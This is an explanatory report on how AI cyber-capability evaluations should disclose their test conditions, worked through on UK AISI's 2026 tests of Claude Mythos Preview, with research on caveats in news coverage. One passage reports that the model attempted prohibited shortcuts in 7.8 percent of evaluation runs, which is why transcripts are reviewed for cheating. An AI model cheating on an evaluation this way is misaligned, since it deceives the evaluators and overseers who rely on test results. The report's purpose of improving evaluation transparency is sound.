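Existing proposals already give different readers different amounts of detail. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, March 2024) proposed tiered reporting of red-team results, with a central body to receive the full record. ISED divides readers into the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the problems. STREAM's version is the most practical for a single report. A developer may omit sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report.

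An offensive-capability exercise could work the same way:

1. The testers write a complete record before they decide what to remove.
2. They move the sensitive parts to a restricted annex, and mark each gap in the public version with the kind of material and the reason for removing it.
3. They publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone later changes the annex, the code will no longer match.
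4. An outside reviewer reads both versions and publishes a signed statement beside the result.

The reviewer should state whether anything in the annex would change a reasonable interpretation of the headline claim, since readers can't check this themselves. Stating only that "the redactions were appropriate" is not enough, because the testers may have had good reason to remove a fact that also weakens their claim. If a model needed a secret hint to find a flaw, the testers can report publicly that it received a hint without revealing what the hint was.

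Readers also need to know the limits of the review. After the Hugging Face breach, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that it covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators could still have answered those questions well, but someone told only that outsiders had investigated the breach might assume they were free to pursue other questions too.

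More access can make a review much better, depending on what the reviewer has to check. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with different amounts of model access, data and computing power. In one experiment, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or substituted its response to another input, and access to the model's internal workings was decisive. In another, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, and data and computing power mattered more. Both experiments used small, simple models, so the results may not carry over to large ones. But they suggest that checking a developer's honesty requires more than the documents the developer supplies. On a cyber range, for example, a reviewer could repeat a few randomly chosen runs.

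### Who pays, who edits and who may disagree

An outside reviewer can also have conflicts of interest. The developer often chooses the evaluator, controls its access to the model and may hire it again. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In September 2026 it named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had acknowledged that evaluation should not work this way.

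Control over publication can matter more than payment. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals.

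*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

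Letting a company remove secrets from a report is much easier to defend than letting it approve the whole report, which would allow it to delay or soften a conclusion it disliked. But even a small cut can mislead readers. For example, removing "in one of 40 attempts" from a statement that the model broke in would hide how rarely it succeeded. Evaluators should therefore be free to disclose every cut, the general reason for it, and whether they think it affects the conclusion.

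Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. A label such as "independently evaluated" would hide these differences.

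Evaluators that take no money from AI companies may have other ties. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the independence of CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, after the White House asked its officials to report informally to one of its offices. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with strong views on the risks of AI. Such ties do not show that any particular result is wrong. Few qualified evaluators have no ties, so requiring disclosure is more realistic than prohibiting ties. METR already marks some of its evaluation reports as partnerships with the developer (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*), but readers cannot learn from that word alone who paid or who could edit the text.

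Security product testing offers a precedent for handling disputes between testers and companies. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose members include testers and antivirus companies, adopted a testing protocol in 2018. Testers who follow it publish their plan before the test, notify the companies whose products they will test, and let those companies comment on the plan and the results. AI testers could similarly publish a developer's objections beside the result. Readers would see both views, and the developer would have less reason to demand control over the report.

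Testers may disagree about how to interpret the results, and one of STREAM's criteria requires a report to describe any notable disagreements or state that there were none. Readers learn far more from this than from the risk rating alone. In the standard's invented example, three of eight team members object to the rating for different reasons, and an outside panel upholds it by two votes to one.

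If red-team members could not safely disagree, a lack of recorded disagreements is weak evidence that they agreed. The report should therefore state whether members could publish a dissent and who could edit it. A good rule would let any member add a short statement, from which the outside reviewer could remove only details that would help an attacker. Managers should not make these cuts when the statement disputes their own conclusion.

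### Attach the conditions to every copy

Organisations should expect some results to leak, as an account of Pacific Vision did. Readers of leaked results won't see the test conditions if these are stated only in an appendix that wasn't forwarded with the results.

The conditions should therefore appear wherever the result does, including internal emails, slides and draft press releases. On a chart, they belong inside the image, because people copy charts without their captions. One line is often enough:

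*7 of 10 runs succeeded. Safeguards off, no defenders, started inside the network, 50 million tokens per run. Not a test of the released product.*

The line that labels a result must contain nothing too sensitive to publish, because sensitive details would make a leak worse. Testers can write it from the public part of the disclosure statement before the first run, leaving a space for the result, and update it if the conditions change. They should also keep a publishable version of the whole statement ready, so that they can publish the dated statement within hours if the result leaks.

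Someone who wants to mislead people can still delete the label, but most people who pass on a result probably just repeat what is in front of them. The label also protects the organisation's own managers, who may make decisions from a single slide without seeing the full report.

### Cost, gaming and box-ticking

Developers often write their reports just before a release, when safety teams have little time. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden by asking mainly for information that a rigorous evaluation would already produce. When they wrote sample answers, they found that many criteria took only a few sentences to address.

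Outside review is more expensive. Even the brief investigation of the Hugging Face breach took three researchers six working days, and a small security firm could not pay for that each time it published a result. ISED recommends matching the amount of disclosure to a system's risk and potential impact. A small firm could publish a one-page statement without an annex, while a developer that cites a test as evidence that a powerful model is safe to release should pay for a thorough outside review.

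Companies may also learn to satisfy a standard without becoming more open, and ISED warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming. A developer could run 20 tests, publish the five that suit it and describe those five perfectly. A checklist for published tests would not reveal the other 15. Registering the list of planned tests with the outside reviewer would partly solve this, because the reviewer could later say how many are missing from the report. Publishing the individual gaps instead of a total score would also help, because a company could not make up for hiding its failed attempts by describing its grading in detail.

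People could also start filling in the same standard without thinking. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, testers have to state the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key, because a general question about how the test was developed would invite a vague answer. The framework in *Evaluation Cards* is deliberately more permissive, which suits unusual tests but makes it easier to omit something important. Testers can keep some of that flexibility by allowing "not recorded" and "not applicable, because..." as answers, but not blanks. Epstein admitted several such gaps in the statement about AI judges, so readers could take them into account.

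## A disclosure statement worked through on one evaluation

A one-page disclosure statement can cover purpose, rules, resources, access and adjudication. The table below lists what it should contain. No published standard has these five headings or this exact selection of items. The combination is original to this reference, but more than half of the items come from earlier proposals.

| Head | Items from published proposals | Items added here |
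|---|---|---|
| Purpose | From tairc, the question and the decision it should inform; from ISED, conflicts of interest | Claims the exercise cannot support |
| Rules | From NIST's guide to security testing, the goal and the permitted actions | Rule changes, hints, restarts and excluded runs; treatment of runs that broke a rule |
| Resources | From STREAM, attempts, uncertainty, limits and a human comparison; from Feffer and colleagues, cost | Number of runs that reached a limit |
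| Access | From STREAM, the model version, harness and safeguards | Internet access; starting position; the target's protections; defenders and alarms |
| Adjudication | From STREAM, the standard for success; from Epstein, the noise floor and the number of rulings behind the headline | Who could edit or block the report |

Most of the added items come from cases in which people drew the wrong conclusion because they lacked that information. For example, Millennium Challenge 2002 is the reason for logging rule changes, and the F-35's mock dogfights are a reason for listing missing equipment.

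Government testers have reported some of these items for years. US AISI (2024), the American institute that later became CAISI, included separate headings for agent design, the number and cost of runs, uncertainty, and transcript review in its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model.

### What AISI tested in April 2026

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the statement because many people quoted its results and AISI published several follow-ups. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and AISI reported that month on how it performed in capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges.

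Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, which AISI grades "expert". No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. The grade describes the task, not people the model competed against. Expert tasks typically call for ten or more years of experience in cybersecurity, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

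The 73 percent is an average over five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It could mean that the model always solved about three-quarters of the tasks and never solved the rest, or that it solved every task in about three-quarters of its attempts. The April post also doesn't give the number of expert tasks. In July, AISI described a 70-task subset of its suite that had only eight expert tasks. The full suite had 96 tasks, so the April score may rest on more than eight expert tasks. If it rests on eight, changing one task from never solved to always solved would raise the score by 12.5 percentage points.

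The more widely quoted result comes from The Last Ones, a range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, as many as the best single run in AISI's earlier study of seven models. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

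The average doesn't show how widely the runs differed. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so the seven incomplete runs averaged only about 18 steps each, not much further than Opus 4.6 got. The new model's advantage came mostly from the runs in which it completed the attack.

Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary IT systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial equipment in a power station or factory. AISI pointed this out itself, but did not state how many attempts the model had made or how many steps it had completed.

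### The statement filled in

Each disclosure statement covers one headline claim. The one below covers the claim that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. "Not stated" means that the item appears in neither the April post nor the abstract of the range paper, AISI's study of multi-step attacks. The paper's full text may well include some of these items, so the label does not mean that AISI withheld them.

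| Head | Item | AISI's entry in April 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Question and decision | To assess the model's cyber capabilities; no decision or danger threshold | Partly disclosed |
| | Claims it cannot support | Whether the model could attack well-defended systems | Disclosed |
| | Conflicts of interest | None given | Not stated |
| Rules | Goal and permitted actions | Full takeover of the network; no list of permitted actions | Partly disclosed |
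| | Changes, hints, restarts, excluded runs | None given | Not stated |
| | Runs that broke a rule | None given | Not stated |
| Resources | Attempts and successes | 3 complete runs in 10; 22 of 32 steps on average | Disclosed |
| | Uncertainty | A chart of the lowest and highest number of steps; no confidence interval | Partly disclosed |
| | Limits | 100 million tokens per run | Disclosed |
| | Runs that reached the limit | None given | Not stated |
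| | Cost | None given | Not stated |
| | Human comparison | 20 hours, labelled as an estimate; no method | Partly disclosed |
| Access | Model version | The name, but not which checkpoint | Partly disclosed |
| | Harness and tools | None given | Not stated |
| | Internet access | None given | Not stated |
| | Safeguards | None given | Not stated |
| | Starting position | Access to the network already gained; nothing on passwords | Partly disclosed |
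| | Target's protections | "Weakly defended", without defensive tools; no list | Partly disclosed |
| | Defenders and alarms | No active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts | Disclosed |
| Adjudication | Standard for success | All 32 steps; nothing on who or what checked them | Partly disclosed |
| | Noise floor and other checks | None given | Not stated |
| | Rulings behind the headline | Ten, one for each run | Disclosed |
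| | Who could edit or block the report | None given | Not stated |

The post fully covers five of the 23 items and partly covers eight. It is better than that tally suggests, because the five include some of the most important items. AISI reports in the main text that the network had no defenders, that alarms had no consequences and that seven of ten attempts fell short, which is enough for a reader to avoid the worst misreadings. AISI also limits its conclusion to match these facts, saying that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network.

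The missing noise floor matters little here, because a takeover of a simulated network is fairly easy to check. But the headline success rate is based on only ten rulings, so one wrong ruling would change it by ten percentage points. Readers would still benefit from knowing how AISI checked the runs.

The model version mattered most. Readers of the April post could not know that AISI had tested the early checkpoint rather than the stronger version Anthropic's partners had. AISI disclosed this in May, so for a month the public result described a weaker model than the one in use.

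AISI filled other gaps later in the year, mostly as a by-product of posts on other subjects:

- In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explained that staff manually review the transcripts behind every capability evaluation it publishes, and that to its knowledge no model had cheated successfully in its reported results. In the tests analysed there, The Decoder reported, Mythos Preview attempted prohibited shortcuts in 7.8 percent of runs, so such a review is necessary.
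- Also in July, NIST published a joint assessment with AISI of another model, which mentions that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path. The model therefore had to find a route that the designers knew existed.
- In August, AISI wrote that open internet access and disabled misuse filters had been standard in its cyber tests. The April test probably had both, but AISI has not confirmed this for that test in particular.

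Anyone who wanted to know the conditions of the April result would therefore have to find and combine at least five documents. A one-page statement in April would have made that search unnecessary, and AISI could have added a dated correction when it received the newer checkpoint.

The estimate of how long a human would need rose from 14 hours in the range paper's abstract to 20 in the April post, and this change still needs an explanation. AISI may have had good reason to revise it, such as consulting more experts. On its narrower tasks, AISI has timed human experts in over a third of cases and estimated the rest, and it warns that the estimates could be too high or too low. A note on who made the estimate for the range, and how, would help readers judge how far to rely on the 20-hour figure.

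### The same institute in December

AISI filled most of these gaps eight months later for its harder range, Zero Energy, so doing so is practical. In April the goal was simply full network takeover. In December, Zorz reports, AISI specified that the models had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the built-in administrator account in the company's research domain. This description is more useful because a computer can check it and readers can see how narrow the goal is.

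AISI also stated where the models started and gave the median run's token use, duration and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than twice the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. The technical report lists the protections that were off and the age of the security updates, and notes that the test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

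These details made the result easier to believe, because an expert who doubted it could see which conditions to question. They needed little space, although AISI had a full technical report to put them in, whereas the April post was only a short summary for general readers.

### Three in ten and six in ten

The missing 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, are about 11 to 60 percent for the early version's three in ten and 31 to 83 percent for the newer version's six in ten.

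The overlap means that the two versions could be equally good, but it doesn't show that they are. An interval for the difference between the two rates compares them more directly. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a range from 12 percentage points in favour of the early version to 60 points in favour of the newer one. The data are therefore consistent with the newer version being slightly worse, slightly better or much better.

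Cooling Tower adds some evidence, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts after the early version had failed. If the early version also made ten attempts and the two were equally good, the newer version would get all three successes about 11 percent of the time. The newer version did better on both ranges, so it is reasonable to believe that it was stronger, but six successes against three do not show that it was twice as good.

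More runs could settle the matter. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. In July AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus at roughly $85, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, 42 runs would cost up to about $18,000 per version. That is a lot to spend on a single result in a blog post, but a government deciding how to respond to a new model could easily afford it.

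Testers can also spread their runs more efficiently with optstop, an open-source tool AISI has since released. It continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough. Testers still have to fix the stopping rule in advance and report it.

An easier improvement would be to publish how many of the 32 steps were completed in each of the ten runs, which is much more informative than pass or fail. Readers could then see, for example, whether the early version's seven incomplete runs all stopped at the same obstacle.

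### Later results on the same range

The April result was out of date within weeks. The table shows the scores that AISI and NIST published on The Last Ones between April and August 2026, with 95 percent Wilson intervals added. All the scores are for a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Published | Complete runs | 95% interval | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% | 16 |
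| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% | In a chart only |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% | In a chart only |
| Kimi K3 | July to August | 1 of 10 | 2 to 40% | 17 |
| Best publicly released model | July to August | 7 of 10 | 40 to 89% | Not given separately |

By August, four publicly released models with closed weights had completed the range. The best two completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, but NIST did not name them alongside those scores. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation.

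Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the first model in the table whose maker planned to let anyone download its weights. Its interval just touches that of the best model, at about 40 percent. But if the two were equally good and had eight successes between them, one of them would get at least seven of the eight only about 2 percent of the time. So the difference between two scores can be fairly strong evidence of a real gap even when their intervals overlap slightly. People who compare models should test the difference instead of checking whether the intervals touch.

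Even a single success by Kimi K3 is significant because its developer can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded, whereas a developer can filter requests to a model that it runs on its own computers. NIST also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, while the US models ran with their safeguards disabled. The scores are therefore fairly comparable, but the same score implies different risks because the public versions of the US models have their safeguards on.

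Some of AISI's narrower tasks became too easy even sooner. By May, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each at least eight hours' work for an expert, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six within that limit, and always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. In February AISI had estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models were well above that trend, but AISI had too few long tasks to tell how far above.

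An average of 28.5 steps leaves a new model only 3.5 steps to improve on, so The Last Ones is also becoming less useful for separating the best models. Zero Energy can still separate some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones on average but failed every run on Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no planted route. This contrast is the best evidence so far that AISI was right to limit its April conclusion to weakly defended networks. The results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra now extend beyond such networks, although Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, had no human or AI defenders responding to the attack.

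Anyone who adds a new score to the table should check the test conditions first, because AISI had tightened its controls on internet access by October.

### Three headline claims for one result

The following claims all describe Mythos Preview's ten attempts at The Last Ones in April.

- **Too strong:** Claude Mythos Preview can break into company networks and take them over.
- **Too weak:** Claude Mythos Preview usually fails to take over even an undefended test network.
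- **Fits:** Given access to a small, undefended test network, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview took it over in 3 of 10 attempts.

"Can break into" is wrong because the model started with access to the network, and getting that access may be the hardest part of a real attack. The third claim replaces the phrase with "given access to".

"Company networks" covers every company, including those with security staff, but AISI tested one network of about 20 machines. "Small" describes its size, "undefended" means that nobody was there to stop the attack, and "test" means that the network was a simulation. Even readers who accept the result need to know that the network was simulated. The UK government wrote in June 2026 that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of real-world use.

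"Usually fails" is accurate, since seven of ten attempts failed, but it suggests that a defender could rely on the failures. On a network where alarms have no consequences, an attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is 30 percent, five attempts have an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Even at 11 percent, the bottom of the confidence interval, ten attempts have about a 69 percent chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰).

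The word "even" implies that the task was easy, but AISI estimated that it would take an expert 20 hours, and no earlier model had completed it. The third claim omits the word so readers can judge the difficulty.

"Can" and "fails" are in the present tense, so they describe what the model is generally able to do, while "took it over in 3 of 10 attempts" describes what happened. Readers can see that the attack worked but was unreliable, and the sentence stays true after other models do better. "An early version of" keeps readers from applying the score to the stronger model that Anthropic's partners had. AISI could have included those words in April only if it knew the checkpoint was an early one. Otherwise it could have given the checkpoint's identifier or the date it received the model.

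The claim that fits has 23 words, which is too long for many headlines. A newspaper could shorten it to "AI takes over small, undefended test network in 3 of 10 tries" and put the other conditions in a line underneath:

*Early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Started with network access, no penalty for alerts, 100 million tokens per run. Safeguards and internet access not stated.*

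## Whether disclosure changes what readers believe

A line stating the test conditions under a headline is useful only if it changes what readers conclude. Testers first have to write the line, and journalists have to keep it. A reporting standard could therefore separately make reports fuller, make news more accurate and improve readers' understanding. The best evidence on all three effects comes from medicine and science news.

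### Fuller reports

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist of what reports of randomised medical trials should include, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients they lost during the trial. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, and the difference was statistically significant on five of those 25.

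One of the five was whether a report explained how the researchers kept recruiters from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to explain this adequately (99 percent confidence interval: 1.25 to 2.61). If 30 of 100 reports in other journals did so, about 54 of 100 in endorsing journals would. Readers can't tell from a trial's results how this was done, just as they can't tell from a success rate how many runs the testers excluded.

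None of the evaluations assigned journals to endorse CONSORT at random, so better journals may have been more likely both to endorse it and to demand full reports. Three of the review's authors also led the CONSORT group. But endorsement could mean as little as a recommendation in a journal's instructions to authors, so enforcing the checklist might achieve more. CONSORT probably made reports somewhat fuller, but the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) still calls the completeness of trial reports inadequate. No comparable evidence exists yet for STREAM.

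A full report can still mislead through "spin", which in this research means presenting results so that a treatment looks better than the data show. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) identified spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer. In 20 of them, the authors described unfavourable results in optimistic language. Even when a checklist makes authors report a disappointing result, it can't easily stop them from describing it as encouraging.

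### What journalists keep

Spin in news stories about research often starts in the researchers' own abstracts. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) followed 41 trials from abstract to press release to news story. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news stories with the same spin. Press releases added spin to only three of the 24 trials whose abstracts had none.

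Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to improve health news by editing press releases. Nine UK press offices sent them 312 drafts about health research, and the researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested matching the strength of the main claims to the evidence, for example by writing that wine "may increase" cancer risk if the study had only observed drinkers. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant change of wording. Press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then examined 2,257 resulting news items.

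| Share of news items with | Researchers suggested it / did not | Press release contained it / did not |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

The middle column shows the randomised comparison, in which only the headline result was statistically significant. The differences in the last column are much bigger, but they could partly reflect which press offices chose to be careful.

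The randomised comparison was weak because many press offices were already writing cautiously and others rejected the suggestions. About 40 percent of press releases had a statement about cause and effect in the groups offered one, compared with 17 percent in the other groups. If putting the statement in a press release raises the share of news items that include it from 1 to 20 percent, this 23-point difference should produce a difference of about 4 points in the news (0.23 × 19). The actual difference was 5 points, about what we would expect if the press releases caused the difference in the last column, although chance could also explain it.

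The last column shows that a caveat in the body of an announcement usually doesn't make it into news coverage. Four in five news items left the caveat out even when the press release included it, and journalists almost never added one when the release lacked it.

Fear of losing coverage is a poor reason to omit conditions. In the randomised comparison, 53 percent of press releases got news coverage when the researchers had suggested a statement, and 56 percent did when they had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. In earlier data from Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues' *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), 63 percent of press releases with a caveat about cause and effect got coverage, compared with 47 percent of those without one. Caution might still reduce sharing on social media, which neither comparison measured.

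Press release writers can also change their habits without a rule. Fewer than 10 percent of press releases about observational studies had an explicit caveat in 2014 and 2015, but over 30 percent of the drafts sent to Adams and colleagues had one before anyone suggested it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports fewer causal overstatements after researchers drew attention to them.

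### What readers conclude

Much less research exists on readers. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (2017), a systematic review, found that only two of 35 reports examined how spin affected readers' interpretation.

One of them was a randomised trial by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They took abstracts with spin from cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, rewrote each without the spin, and gave 300 clinicians one version or the other. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the clinicians were authors, investigators or reviewers of trials. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points less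 rigorous, so their greater distrust of the study did not cancel out the effect of the spin.

The effect on ordinary readers was larger. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, recruited 900 people from an online community of patients and carers. Each person read one news story, either as published with spin or rewritten without it, and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

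| Research behind the story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial in people, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Late-stage randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These differences are large, around 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. But most participants were women over 50, and the researchers had emailed more than 80,000 people to find 900. The rewritten stories also had new headlines and less enthusiastic wording as well as added caveats, so nobody can tell how much the caveats contributed.

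A lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate. For laboratory and animal studies, the researchers' standard caveat was that fewer than 1 percent of such drugs win approval for patients. Readers of the rewritten stories rated the likelihood of benefit at 5.8 out of 10. These ratings aren't literal probabilities, but many of these readers were probably still far too hopeful.

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of a caveat better by comparing news reports with and without one. In three experiments, readers thought the researchers sounded more cautious when a report had a caveat, and they found those reports just as interesting and easy to follow. But a reader can notice the researchers' caution and still misunderstand what they tested.

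Wicke (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, notes that disclosing scientific uncertainty usually does no harm, but that in studies about COVID-19 it often reduced trust in expert guidance and willingness to take precautions. That exception may matter for cyber warnings, where people must also act on incomplete evidence. Who states the caveat may also matter. SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes an experiment in which caveats made a news story more credible only when they came from scientists involved in the study. Testers therefore have a reason to state the limits of their results before critics do.

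### Eight articles about Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and warned that the network had no active defenders. The warning came near the end of the post, under "Implications", not in the opening summary. The eight articles below were hand-picked, so they show what can happen to such a caveat but not how often it happens.

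- **In the headline and the text:** The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.
- **In the text only:** Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* and BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve Before*.
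- **In neither:** Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* and Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, on the technology site DIGIT.

Six of the eight articles kept the caveat somewhere, a much higher share than in the health news that Adams and colleagues studied. But most of these publications specialise in technology or security, and their writers may read sources more closely than general reporters do.

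Computing did report that AISI had given the model explicit instructions and access to the network, two conditions that AISI stated near the top of its post. It omitted the condition that AISI stated at the end. Position may explain the difference, but one article can't prove that. Computing's headline also put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, although the word does not appear in AISI's post.

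Even articles that reported this condition misreported others. CyberScoop mistook two of AISI's difficulty grades for skill levels of human users, and concluded that Mythos had narrowed the gap between amateur and mid-level hackers, which AISI had not tested. BeInCrypto's headline shortened "before April 2025" to "before", which wrongly implies that Mythos was the first model to solve any expert task. When AISI published results for the newer version in May, Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities, but Anthropic's partners already had that version.

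Two official letters also left out the caveat that the test had no defenders. *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from two UK ministers to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), called Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before. Six days later, the communications regulator Ofcom described the same evaluation to operators of essential services, using "incrementally" instead of "substantially" (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). The omission probably did little harm to the ministers' advice to fix basic weaknesses, since the test was good evidence of a danger to badly defended companies. A company with a good security team would have had more trouble judging its own risk from either letter.

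### When a caveat becomes a dismissal

Publishing a caveat can also encourage people to ignore a real warning. AISI wrote that it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Help Net Security's opening reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably" attack hardened networks, although the article quoted AISI correctly further down. Quinn cited the uncertainty to argue that Mythos fell short of Anthropic's claims. But AISI had not tested Mythos against a well-defended system, so its results were not evidence that the model would fail against one.

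This kind of reassurance can also go out of date quickly. Quinn noted that the early version had failed on a range, and within a month AISI reported that the newer version had completed it.

The same caveat helped experts correct exaggerated accounts. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, told The Record that Mythos was like a striker who scores brilliantly against teams with no goalkeeper but has not yet faced a great one. Readers who would never open AISI's post can understand from this comparison both what Mythos achieved and what was not tested. Without AISI's caveat, Martin would have had no public basis for the correction. Epoch AI likewise relied on published test conditions when it compared results from different laboratories.

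A few people who understand the test conditions can inform many others, which is on balance a good argument for disclosure even if most readers never look at the details. But this depends on an expert noticing the claim and a journalist calling the expert, and by then the original headline may have spread widely. Testers shouldn't rely on this process to tell readers about the condition that matters most.

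### Put the decisive condition in the claim

*UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* reports that press officers cared whether a caveat was present, but not necessarily where it appeared. Journalists have repeatedly pointed out that people are unlikely to read a whole article, so a caveat in the last paragraph may not reach many readers, even if it satisfies the person who wrote it.

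The headline claim should therefore include the decisive condition. "Took over an undefended test network" is harder to separate from its condition than "took over a network" followed by a paragraph about defenders. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, 60 percent of news headlines matched the evidence when the press release's headline did, while only 20 percent of news items kept a separate statement about cause and effect. These figures are not directly comparable, because many news headlines matched the evidence even when the press release's headline did not. Compared with press releases without those features, the rates rose by 28 points for headlines and about 19 for the statements, which still slightly favours wording the claim itself carefully.

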